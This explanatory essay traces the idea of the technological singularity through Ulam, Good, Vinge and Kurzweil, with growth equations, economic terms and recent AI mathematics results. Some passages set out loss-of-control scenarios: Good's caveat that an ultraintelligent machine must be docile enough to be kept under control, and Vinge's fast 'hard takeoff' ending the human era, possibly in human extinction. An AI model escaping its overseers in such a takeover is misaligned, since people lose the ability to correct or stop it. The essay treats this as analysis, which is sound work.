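# The technological singularity in Vinge, Kurzweil and economics

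## Where the word comes from, and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event or period in which technology changes human life so fast or so deeply that the past is no longer much of a guide. Writers have used the term for quite different things. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), meant the arrival of minds greater than human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, meant a future period of technological change so rapid that human life "will be irreversibly transformed", as quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011). The economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, meant a boundary in the growth of computing and artificial intelligence after which economic growth accelerates sharply.

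"The singularity" can refer to a new kind of mind, a pace of change or a growth rate, and any of these could occur without the others. A superhuman machine confined to a laboratory would meet Vinge's definition without changing national income. Economic growth could speed up severalfold because of cheap machinery that nobody would call intelligent. So evidence about one of these is often no evidence about another, and much of the argument over the singularity depends on which one the speaker means.

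### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or other object is undefined or stops being well behaved. The standard example is 1/x, which is undefined only at x = 0 and grows without bound as x approaches zero from above. If the horizontal axis is time, a curve that grows this way as it approaches a definite date has a finite-time singularity. These are common in idealised mechanics. For example, a ball that loses the same fraction of its energy on every bounce makes infinitely many bounces before it comes to rest, and the frequency of the bounces goes to infinity at a time that can be calculated. A real ball stops after finitely many bounces, because the idealised model fails once the bounces become very small.

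Some singularities involve no infinity. The graph of the absolute value of x has a corner at zero, where the function is finite but its slope is undefined. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster as x approaches zero.

In physics, a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). The usual test is whether spacetime contains a path that ends and cannot be extended, so that a particle following it would run out of spacetime after a finite time. Black holes, regions from which not even light escapes, typically have a singularity at the centre.

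The event horizon of a black hole, which is distinct from the singularity, is the surface from inside which no signal ever reaches an outside observer. A person falling in would notice nothing special on crossing it, and no local measurement could locate it. To someone watching from a safe distance, the falling person would seem to slow down and hang forever just above the surface.

Writers on technology have borrowed both the horizon and the singularity from black holes, often without saying which they mean. The claim that nobody today can see past the singularity is an analogy with the horizon, while the claim that growth becomes infinite is an analogy with the singularity itself. An ordinary black hole has both features, but technology need not. Growth that heads for infinity on a known date is predictable until that date, and a future of modest growth could still be one that nobody foresaw.

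### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) first tied the word to technology in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, a memorial article about a friend of twenty-five years who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Human affairs could not go on in the form people knew beyond that point. The preceding sentence describes another of von Neumann's worries, that humanity might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things.

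Later writers have put more weight on this sentence than it can support. It is Ulam's recollection, and he does not say which of the two men chose the word. He gives no date or mechanism. It is also unclear whether "essential singularity" carried its technical meaning. If it did, it refers to a function that settles on no value, rather than a curve that rises ever more steeply. Von Neumann did work on computing machines and the theory of automata, as Ulam describes elsewhere in the article, but the sentence does not mention machines that think. Vinge, who quotes it, noticed this and took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

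The statistician I. J. Good (1965) brought thinking machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes that condition, but many later quotations of the passage end just before it. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles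 the machines it designed would devise.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and so can its successor. The sequence happens only if each machine does what it is capable of, so Chalmers sets aside disasters, disinclination and deliberate prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems.

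Even if all of that is granted, the argument establishes only that each machine surpasses the last, not how big the steps are or how long they take. The gains could shrink, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which rises forever but never reaches 2. An explosion requires the further premise that the gains do not dwindle, and modern statements of the idea include it. In the version that the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes, the intelligence of artificial agents grows at a rapidly accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of their makers.

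Ulam wrote about progress in general and the whole human way of life, without explaining what drives the acceleration. Good's paper identified a specific cause, a loop in which machines design machines. Vinge later used Ulam's word, "singularity", for the event Good described, beginning, by Chalmers's account, with a 1983 opinion article.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Good's loop is a case of feedback: the thing that grows also drives the growth. How much follows from this depends on how strong the feedback is, and a single equation is enough to see it:

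dx/dt = x^p, starting from x = 1 at t = 0.

Here x is the size of whatever is growing (such as a stock of knowledge or the output of an economy), dx/dt is how fast it grows, and p sets how strongly its size affects that speed.

With p = 1, speed is proportional to size, which gives exponential growth. The solution is x = e^t, where e is about 2.718. The percentage rate of growth never changes, so every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units. The quantity reaches about 148 by t = 5 and about 8,100 by t = 9. It keeps rising forever, but its value is finite at every date. With p below 1, the percentage rate falls as the quantity gets bigger. At p = 0.5, x is only about 12 at t = 5 and 30 at t = 9.

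Now raise p very slightly, to 1.1. Dividing both sides of the equation by x^1.1 and integrating from the starting point gives

10 − 10/x^0.1 = t.

However large x becomes, the left-hand side stays below 10. So x has to run through every finite value before t reaches 10, and there is no time left over. Solved for x, the equation reads

x = (10/(10 − t))^10,

which is 1,024 at t = 5, ten billion at t = 9, and infinite at t = 10. The doublings show what is going on. The first takes about 0.67 units of time and each later one takes about 7 percent less than the one before. Infinitely many intervals that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, here exactly 10.

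In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked through this family of equations. Any exponent p above 1 produces a finite-time singularity. Lowering p towards 1 only postpones it, to t = 100 for p = 1.01 and t = 1,000 for p = 1.001. The singularity disappears only when p reaches 1.

With p = 2, the singularity comes at t = 1 and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that uses the same arithmetic. In that argument, computing speed doubles every two years until machines as capable as people take over the design work. The next doubling still takes two years, but the machines then run twice as fast, so the one after it takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from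 Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting smarter. He grants that the laws of physics would stop the series.

Kurzweil's claims rest on a third curve, double exponential growth, in which the percentage rate of growth itself grows exponentially. Moravec's example is dx/dt = x(1 + log x), where log is the natural logarithm, and its solution is x = e^(e^t − 1). This solution never becomes infinite. The table compares it with the other two.

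| Time t | Exponential (p = 1) | Finite-time singularity (p = 1.1) | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10^64 |
| 9 | about 8,100 | 10 billion | a number with 3,519 digits |
| 10 | about 22,000 | infinite | a number with 9,566 digits |

The curve that stays finite is higher than the p = 1.1 curve, which becomes infinite at t = 10, until less than 10^-955 units of time remain. Whether growth becomes infinite is therefore a separate question from whether it is fast enough to overturn everything. Kurzweil relies on this distinction. In the opening chapter of his book, available as The Kurzweil Library's *SingularityisNear Chapter1*, he writes that growth rates will remain mathematically finite, yet be so extreme that they appear to "rupture the fabric of human history".

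In the first row of the table, at t = 1, the exponential curve and the p = 1.1 curve differ by less than 6 percent. Noisy historical data could easily hide that gap, yet only the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The unit of time is arbitrary. For an economy that starts out growing at 2 percent a year, one unit is fifty years, so the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity after 500 years.

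Such an equation can be useful even if nothing actually becomes infinite. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which mark the limits of where the theories apply. An infinity in a growth model probably means that some factor left out of the equation takes over as the date approaches. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that the whole idea requires a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical. His complaint is fair, because a model can describe the growth accurately and fail only at the end, as with the bouncing ball. But such a model gives no reason to expect anything infinite on the date when the equation reaches infinity, and it can't be used to predict what happens afterwards.

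### Four terms from economics

Economists who took up the word had to say what x is and how to measure it. They usually choose gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids counting a baker's flour twice, once when it is sold to the baker and again in the price of the bread. Statisticians adjust GDP for inflation to compare one year with another, and economic growth normally means growth in this adjusted figure.

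Productivity is output per unit of input. If ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day, their labour productivity is 100 loaves each. If a better oven lets them make 1,500, it rises to 150. Economists also calculate total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. It rises when people find better ways to use the workers and equipment they already have.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. If wages take 65 percent of national income, the capital share is 35 percent. The share matters for growth because an economy can use its output to build more machines, which then add to output, but it cannot produce more workers in the same way. This feedback can be stronger when capital does more of the work.

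How far capital can replace labor depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If every car in a taxi firm needs a driver, cheaper cars do little for the firm, because a driver can't use a second car. The elasticity is then close to zero, and the scarce input, drivers, limits the business. If the cars can drive themselves, the firm can replace drivers with cars whenever that costs less, and the elasticity is high.

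The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose a warehouse spends half its budget on workers and half on robots, and the price of robots then falls by half relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1, the warehouse uses twice as many robots per worker, and robots still take half the budget. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as many per worker, and their share of the budget rises to two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as many per worker, and their share falls to 41 percent even though the warehouse uses more of them.

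An input that keeps getting cheaper thus takes a growing share of income when the value is above one and a shrinking share when it is below one. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, quotes a value of 1.25 from Nordhaus's simulation, where the two inputs are labour and information capital (computers, software and the like). In the warehouse, that value would raise the robots' share of the budget from 50 to only 54 percent after one halving of their price, but to 85 percent after ten.

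## Vinge: the arrival of minds greater than human

From 1982 until at least 2010, Vinge consistently used "singularity" to mean the arrival of minds greater than human. The date he gave for it, the routes to it and the consequences he emphasized changed from text to text.

### The 1983 article and the novel

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. *Singularity*, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, quotes a 2001 *Locus* interview in which he recalled his reasoning. He thought that once an intelligence equal to a human's existed, people would soon stop supplying the creative impetus, so whatever came next would be in some sense unknowable.

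Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a 900-word opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole. He called this transition a singularity, though the impenetrability he had in mind is a property of the event horizon. He thought the problem already troubled science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

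His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) turned the idea into a mystery. A handful of people from the twenty-first century come out of suspended animation after fifty million years and find the Earth empty. They consider alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war, but the story dismisses each explanation, according to the *Introduction* to the 2013 book *Singularities*. One character instead points to the historical record, in which almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years. By 2200, the character says, people could raise human intelligence itself, and by the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but none that the character could understand. In Stewart Brand's account of the plot in *The Clock of the Long Now*, innovations that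 used to take years were arriving in months and then in days when the record stopped.

The superhuman minds in that speech are improved people, not machines that someone built, and they become incomprehensible around the year 2300. In *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis on the idea in fiction, Stephens (2015) takes the passage to mean that humanity transcended to a new state of being rather than dying off. The characters cannot confirm this. If nobody can say what the missing people became, an empty planet is as much evidence for extinction as for transcendence.

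### The argument of 1993

Seven years later, Vinge brought the event forward by more than two centuries and gave an argument for it. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. The abstract predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

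He starts with four ways in which such a mind might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work. In a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) still called the breadth of research one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. By then he had added another route, "Digital Gaia", a world so full of tiny networked sensors and processors that the whole system becomes intelligent. But by his own account, all the routes except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would block most of them at once.

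He therefore relied heavily on the hardware trend, and he reported that experts disagreed widely about how much computing power was needed to match the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, they close a thousandfold gap in twenty years, but a ten-billionfold gap takes sixty-six. Vinge's date depends on the smaller estimates of the gap being closer to correct.

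Vinge then argues that such minds would speed up progress. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. People can run "what-ifs" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, a mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would outpace people as people outpaced natural selection. The comparison shows that better thinking can speed up invention. It helps less with problems where thinking is not the slow part, such as finding out whether a drug is safe over ten years of use.

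Vinge sees "no reason why" faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. This is the loop Good described, and it has the same gap, since Vinge offers little to show that the gains from one mind to the next would not shrink.

If they do, he expects developments that people had thought were a million years away to happen in the next century. People would have to discard their old models of the world. Vinge calls the process an "exponential runaway", but he did not mean that anything reaches infinity. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics, where it means a place where the rules profoundly change.

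Vinge tries to rule out the possibility that people choose to stop, which Chalmers sets aside in his version of the argument. Vinge argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This is a reason to expect bans to be fragile, but it does not show that they always fail, and it would not apply to rivals who each thought the last step to greater-than-human minds would ruin them too.

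### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought the Singularity could also come from making people more intelligent through networks and closer links with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought people were too quick to picture the Singularity as an AI project. He believed that most people working on IA did not recognise it as such. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

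He also thought IA was very likely the easier route. The hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one. Some of his suggested projects were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, or software that treats a working group as a single organism. He wrote that the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

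Other proposals involved linking computers directly to the brain. A link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision. Adding that capacity to a finished brain, on top of its existing pathways, looked harder still. Vinge proposed experimenting on animal embryos, so that the brain could grow around the link. This is in tension with his claim that IA is easy, since a working mind may be a poor thing to build on if nobody can reach its parts.

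With intelligence amplification (IA), the future Vinge had in mind may be unknowable only to people with today's minds. He said in 2010 that many enthusiasts found IA comforting because people who were themselves becoming smarter might find the Singularity as easy to follow as past technological revolutions. He was less comforted, because people carry millions of years of evolved aggression. In 1993 he had written that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". A new mind designed from scratch might be kinder.

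### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used different names for minds that are faster than human ones and minds that are better. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs at higher speed. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, because he believed that any mind of fixed capacity starts to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At that speed, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of experience.

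Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He admits he cannot define strong superhumanity precisely, but he describes some of its features. Such minds could communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem.

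Chalmers later drew much the same distinction, between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. Weak superhumanity would be enough to make progress much faster, but the results would still be comprehensible, because a slow human mind could follow whatever a fast one thought of, given enough time. Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable therefore depends on strong superhumanity, and he says that the best guesses about life after the Singularity come from thinking about that strong form.

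The dog example is Vinge's main argument that strong superhumanity is possible. It shows that speed does not turn a lesser kind of mind into a greater one, but not that any mind can stand as far above people as people stand above dogs. Unlike dogs, people write things down, build instruments and teach one another methods that no individual could have invented. Vinge assumes that these abilities still leave some ideas out of human reach. Perhaps they do, and only seem sufficient to those who have them, or perhaps they bring any idea within reach, given long enough.

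### A new mind, a runaway and an unknowable future

"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote in 1993. Without it he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this picture from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a comfortable golden age in which progress comes to an end. For Vinge, then, a world with abundance, fast invention and miraculous technology would still not have reached the Singularity if it had only human minds to run it.

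A few pages later in the same essay, however, Vinge calls the intellectual runaway "the essence of the Singularity". Elsewhere, the essence seems to be that nobody can see ahead. In a 1995 *Wired* piece archived by Elon University, he says he uses the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The essay treats a new mind, a runaway and an unknowable future as one event, though any one of them could happen without the others.

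A superhuman mind could find designing its successor much harder than its engineers had found designing it. The new mind would speed up progress without causing a runaway. A runaway could also happen without strongly superhuman thought, as in a speed explosion. And the future could become unforeseeable without any new minds, because too much was changing at once, which is how Vinge understood von Neumann's remark. In the *Locus* interview, Vinge said that he and von Neumann agreed that the future would be unknowable but disagreed about why.

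Vinge's support for his claims is also uneven. He backs the arrival of a new mind with the hardware trend and the several routes to it, and the runaway with Good's loop. For the claim that the future is unknowable, he relies mainly on analogies with animals. The most extreme comes from a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), in which he says that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. But people, unlike flatworms, have a concept of the future and can at least say which of their assumptions would fail. A debate in 1998 centred on whether that lets them see anything useful past the event.

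Vinge did not hold consistently to the extreme version. In the 1993 essay, he speculates at length about what comes afterwards. Humans might go extinct, or human-level minds might survive as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. At best, people become their own successors. In his 2005 slides, he says only that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, which is compatible with making forecasts. Asked in 2010 whether anyone had learned more about the world after the Singularity, he said no, but he thought the run-up to it was a more tractable question.

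By then he had also changed his favourite comparison. He still saw the rise of humans among the animals as the most recent precedent, but he thought the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be closer to what was happening. That comparison suggests many new kinds of mind instead of a single successor to humanity. He did not know whether that variety would appear, or whether the first minds to arrive would block the rest.

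### Signs of approach and signs of failure

Vinge expected symptoms before the singularity. The difficulty science-fiction writers faced would spread to other arts. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce every visible effect. Automation would reach higher and higher-level jobs. Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already removed much low-level drudgery, and he thought truly productive work would fall to an ever smaller elite until the long-predicted technological unemployment finally arrived. Radical ideas would also become commonplace faster. When he began writing, a new idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

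None of these symptoms requires a superhuman mind. Machines that stopped improving slightly below human ability could still put many people out of work and flood the world with new products. The result would be technical riches that society fails to absorb, which Vinge contrasted with the Singularity. Rising automation would precede either outcome.

The symptoms would not give a date either. Vinge thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. His 2005 slides distinguish a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people may argue about when it began and ended, from a hard takeoff, which lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. In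 a 2008 article that Gizmodo quotes, he argued that a hard takeoff was possible partly because malicious software can spread so fast, and partly because early humans changed the world so much faster than other animals did.

Vinge was unusually willing to describe how he might be wrong. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue them. Computers would be very powerful and digital signal processing would be excellent, but nothing would ever "wake up".

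By 2005 Vinge had come to see software as the likely point of failure. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) gave a half-joking rule that the maximum effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of hardware power. If the rule were true, each doubling of hardware power would add only the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in computing would produce only linear progress in software.

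The 2007 talk presents this as an imagined history, the "Age of Failed Dreams". Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, ends even though no physical limit is in sight. Materials research then stagnates because it needs better computers. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity went. People have excellent entertainment and enormous databases that they cannot exploit. Vinge offered this as one scenario among several, and still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

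### The window from 2005 to 2030

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge also named calendar dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract's thirty years ended in 2023, but that prediction was about having the means, whereas the 2005–2030 window is for the event itself. He stood by the window in his 2008 article *Signs of the Singularity*, provided that the world avoided catastrophe, and again in 2010. As of December 2026, the window has four years left.

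The failure Vinge described in 1993 did not happen on schedule. In 2010 he noted that computers had reached petaflops, or a million billion operations a second, and still seemed to be following Moravec's projection. The scenario of software failure in his 2007 talk now looks wrong as well, and some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

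A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic had reported that its model Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a new result about those zeros while trying. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent checks have certified it, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

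How close this comes to Vinge's Singularity depends on which of his definitions one uses. In his talks of 2007 and 2010, Vinge required creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A system that proves what the best mathematicians could not has met that standard in part of one dimension. His 1993 wording, "greater-than-human intelligence", is looser, but he cannot have meant superiority in a single field, because he noted in the same essay that chess programs could already beat almost everyone. Research mathematics is a much broader test than chess, because it requires inventing new ideas as well as searching for good moves. In 2008 he borrowed an image from Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do were once a continent and have shrunk to an archipelago. Mathematics was one of the higher islands. To meet the stricter definition, machines would have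 to surpass people in every field, including the arts and practical judgement about other people.

It is also unclear which of Vinge's routes the proof belongs to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) quoted Alpöge as writing that he had found it "working with Claude". Vinge's projects for intelligence amplification included such teams, in which a person's intuition guides a machine through a hard problem. If the pair counts as a single superhuman mathematician, the threshold is lower than for a machine working alone, and people could argue for years about when somebody crossed it. In 2008, Vinge foresaw such an argument arising if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being.

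Evidence of a runaway would have to come from how quickly AI systems produce better AI systems and how much of that work people still do, so a proof is not evidence of one. It does offer a small example of the unknowable. According to Radar Digital, on 25 November mathematicians had a proof that a computer had verified line by line, but still no complete explanation of it for human readers. That may only be because nobody had yet had time to write one. Mathematicians also knew exactly what it proved, because Bernhard Riemann had stated the problem in 1859, whereas in his novel Vinge imagined successors whose goals people could not understand at all.

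## Kurzweil: accelerating technology and the merger with machines

Kurzweil argues that technological change has been speeding up for as long as technology has existed, and he expects this trend to lead to superhuman intelligence. In Vinge's account, a new kind of mind comes first and causes the faster progress.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil defined the Singularity by its pace alone, as technological change "so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), he called it a future period and the culmination of a merger between people and their technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he uses the word for an event in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud, and so gain millions of times the computing power they were born with. He now stresses that the word is a metaphor, and still expects growth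 rates to remain finite.

Over those years Kurzweil's emphasis moved from the pace of change to the merger. He connects the two by arguing that unaided human brains could not keep up with ever faster progress, so the acceleration can continue only if thinking moves to faster hardware. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's, think a million times faster, and make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the extra speed alone would account for the century if experiments sped up as much as thought.

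### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law applies to what he calls evolutionary processes, including biological evolution and technology, in which the products of one stage help create the next. DNA gave life a way to record successful designs, which made later evolution faster. Similarly, Kurzweil (2020) writes in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers use computers that fill in many of the details of the next design.

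Any particular method eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm, and says each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off. As it levels off, investment in possible replacements grows. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then transistors had found a market in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes. The overall exponential growth is made up of a series of these S-curves.

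The cascade continues only if a successor is ready each time. Kurzweil can point to four such transitions in computing, but they do not guarantee a fifth. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. In 2024 he still described transistors reaching their physical limits as a future event.

In Kurzweil's second feedback loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. This spending increases the growth rate itself, which is why he expects double exponential growth.

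The standard objection is that exponential growth exhausts its resources, as happens when rabbits multiply in a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two almost unbounded resources, its own accumulated order (information that fits a purpose) and the variety of its surroundings. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but does not expect these limits to matter before 2100. His reply works better for ideas than for money, because spending on computers can outgrow the economy only until it makes up a large part of it. After that, the second loop can run no faster than the economy grows.

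### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. For each one, he plots how many instructions per second a buyer got for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those used for the 1890 US census
- relay-based machines, such as the one that helped break German codes in the Second World War
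- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
- transistor-based computers, used in the first space launches
- computers built from integrated circuits

Moore's law describes only the last of these. Sceptics have explained it as a target that chipmakers set themselves and then worked to meet, but that explanation doesn't extend to the earlier ones, since no such target existed in 1910.

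Kurzweil plotted computing speed per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and found that the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

His later figures fit that pattern less well. In 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000 by 2023. The increase he reported works out to one doubling every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. He also reports a 1.6-trillion-fold improvement since 1959, which implies a doubling about every twenty months between 1959 and 2005. On his newer data, growth has sped up a little but never settled at the yearly doubling he described in 2001 and 2005. He now calls the trend a roughly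 straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth.

### The model

Kurzweil derives both kinds of growth from a short model, in the 2001 essay and again in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

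V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially at the constant rate ab, and computing power grows with it.

To get double exponential growth, he adds N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially by itself, so that N = N₀e^(ct). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by power:

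dW/dt = bNV = ke^(ct)W, where k = abN₀.

The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)].

We can check this by differentiating. The expression in square brackets has slope ke^(ct), so dW/dt = ke^(ct)W, as required. The growth rate of knowledge is ke^(ct), which itself grows exponentially.

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, which simplifies to W proportional to exp(Ct²), and Sandberg repeats that form in his review of singularity models. It fails the same check, because its derivative is 2CtW, so the growth rate would rise linearly instead of exponentially. The error matters little, because the curve Kurzweil fitted to his machines is a true double exponential. On that curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

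The fitted curve poses a more serious problem for the model. According to the equations, the growth rate should rise in proportion to spending. Kurzweil says the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. Yet the growth rate on his curve only about doubled between the mid-1940s and 2005. If the model were right, even a thousandfold increase in spending would have cut the doubling time from over two years to less than a day. Extra spending must therefore have produced far less acceleration than he assumes.

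The feedback loop also cannot explain the early data. Computers did little to help design computers until well after 1950, but speed per dollar had been doubling every three years since 1910. Human engineers and general industrial progress presumably drove that growth, and the model includes neither.

Sandberg asks why spending, N, should grow independently of W. If better computers make the economy richer, N should depend on W. If N is proportional to W, then dW/dt is proportional to W², which is the p = 2 case from the first section and has a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil considers this equation in his appendix but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches the data so far.

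Kurzweil also derives double exponential growth from the value of networks. He assumes that the internet's value to each user is proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, so doubling its size makes it more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. The total value to n users is then proportional to n log n. If the growth rate of knowledge (W) depends on the amount of knowledge in the same way, then dW/dt is proportional to W log W, which gives double exponential growth without any assumption about spending. But he applies the network formula to knowledge by analogy and does not test that step separately.

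### A century of progress in twenty-five years

Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that, measured at the year 2000's rate, people will make a century of progress in 25 years and about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

If the rate of progress starts at 1 and doubles smoothly every ten years, the progress made in T years is the area under the curve 2^(t/10), which is 14.43 × (2^(T/10) − 1). This comes to about 67 years of progress at the starting rate over 25 years, and about 14,800 over a century.

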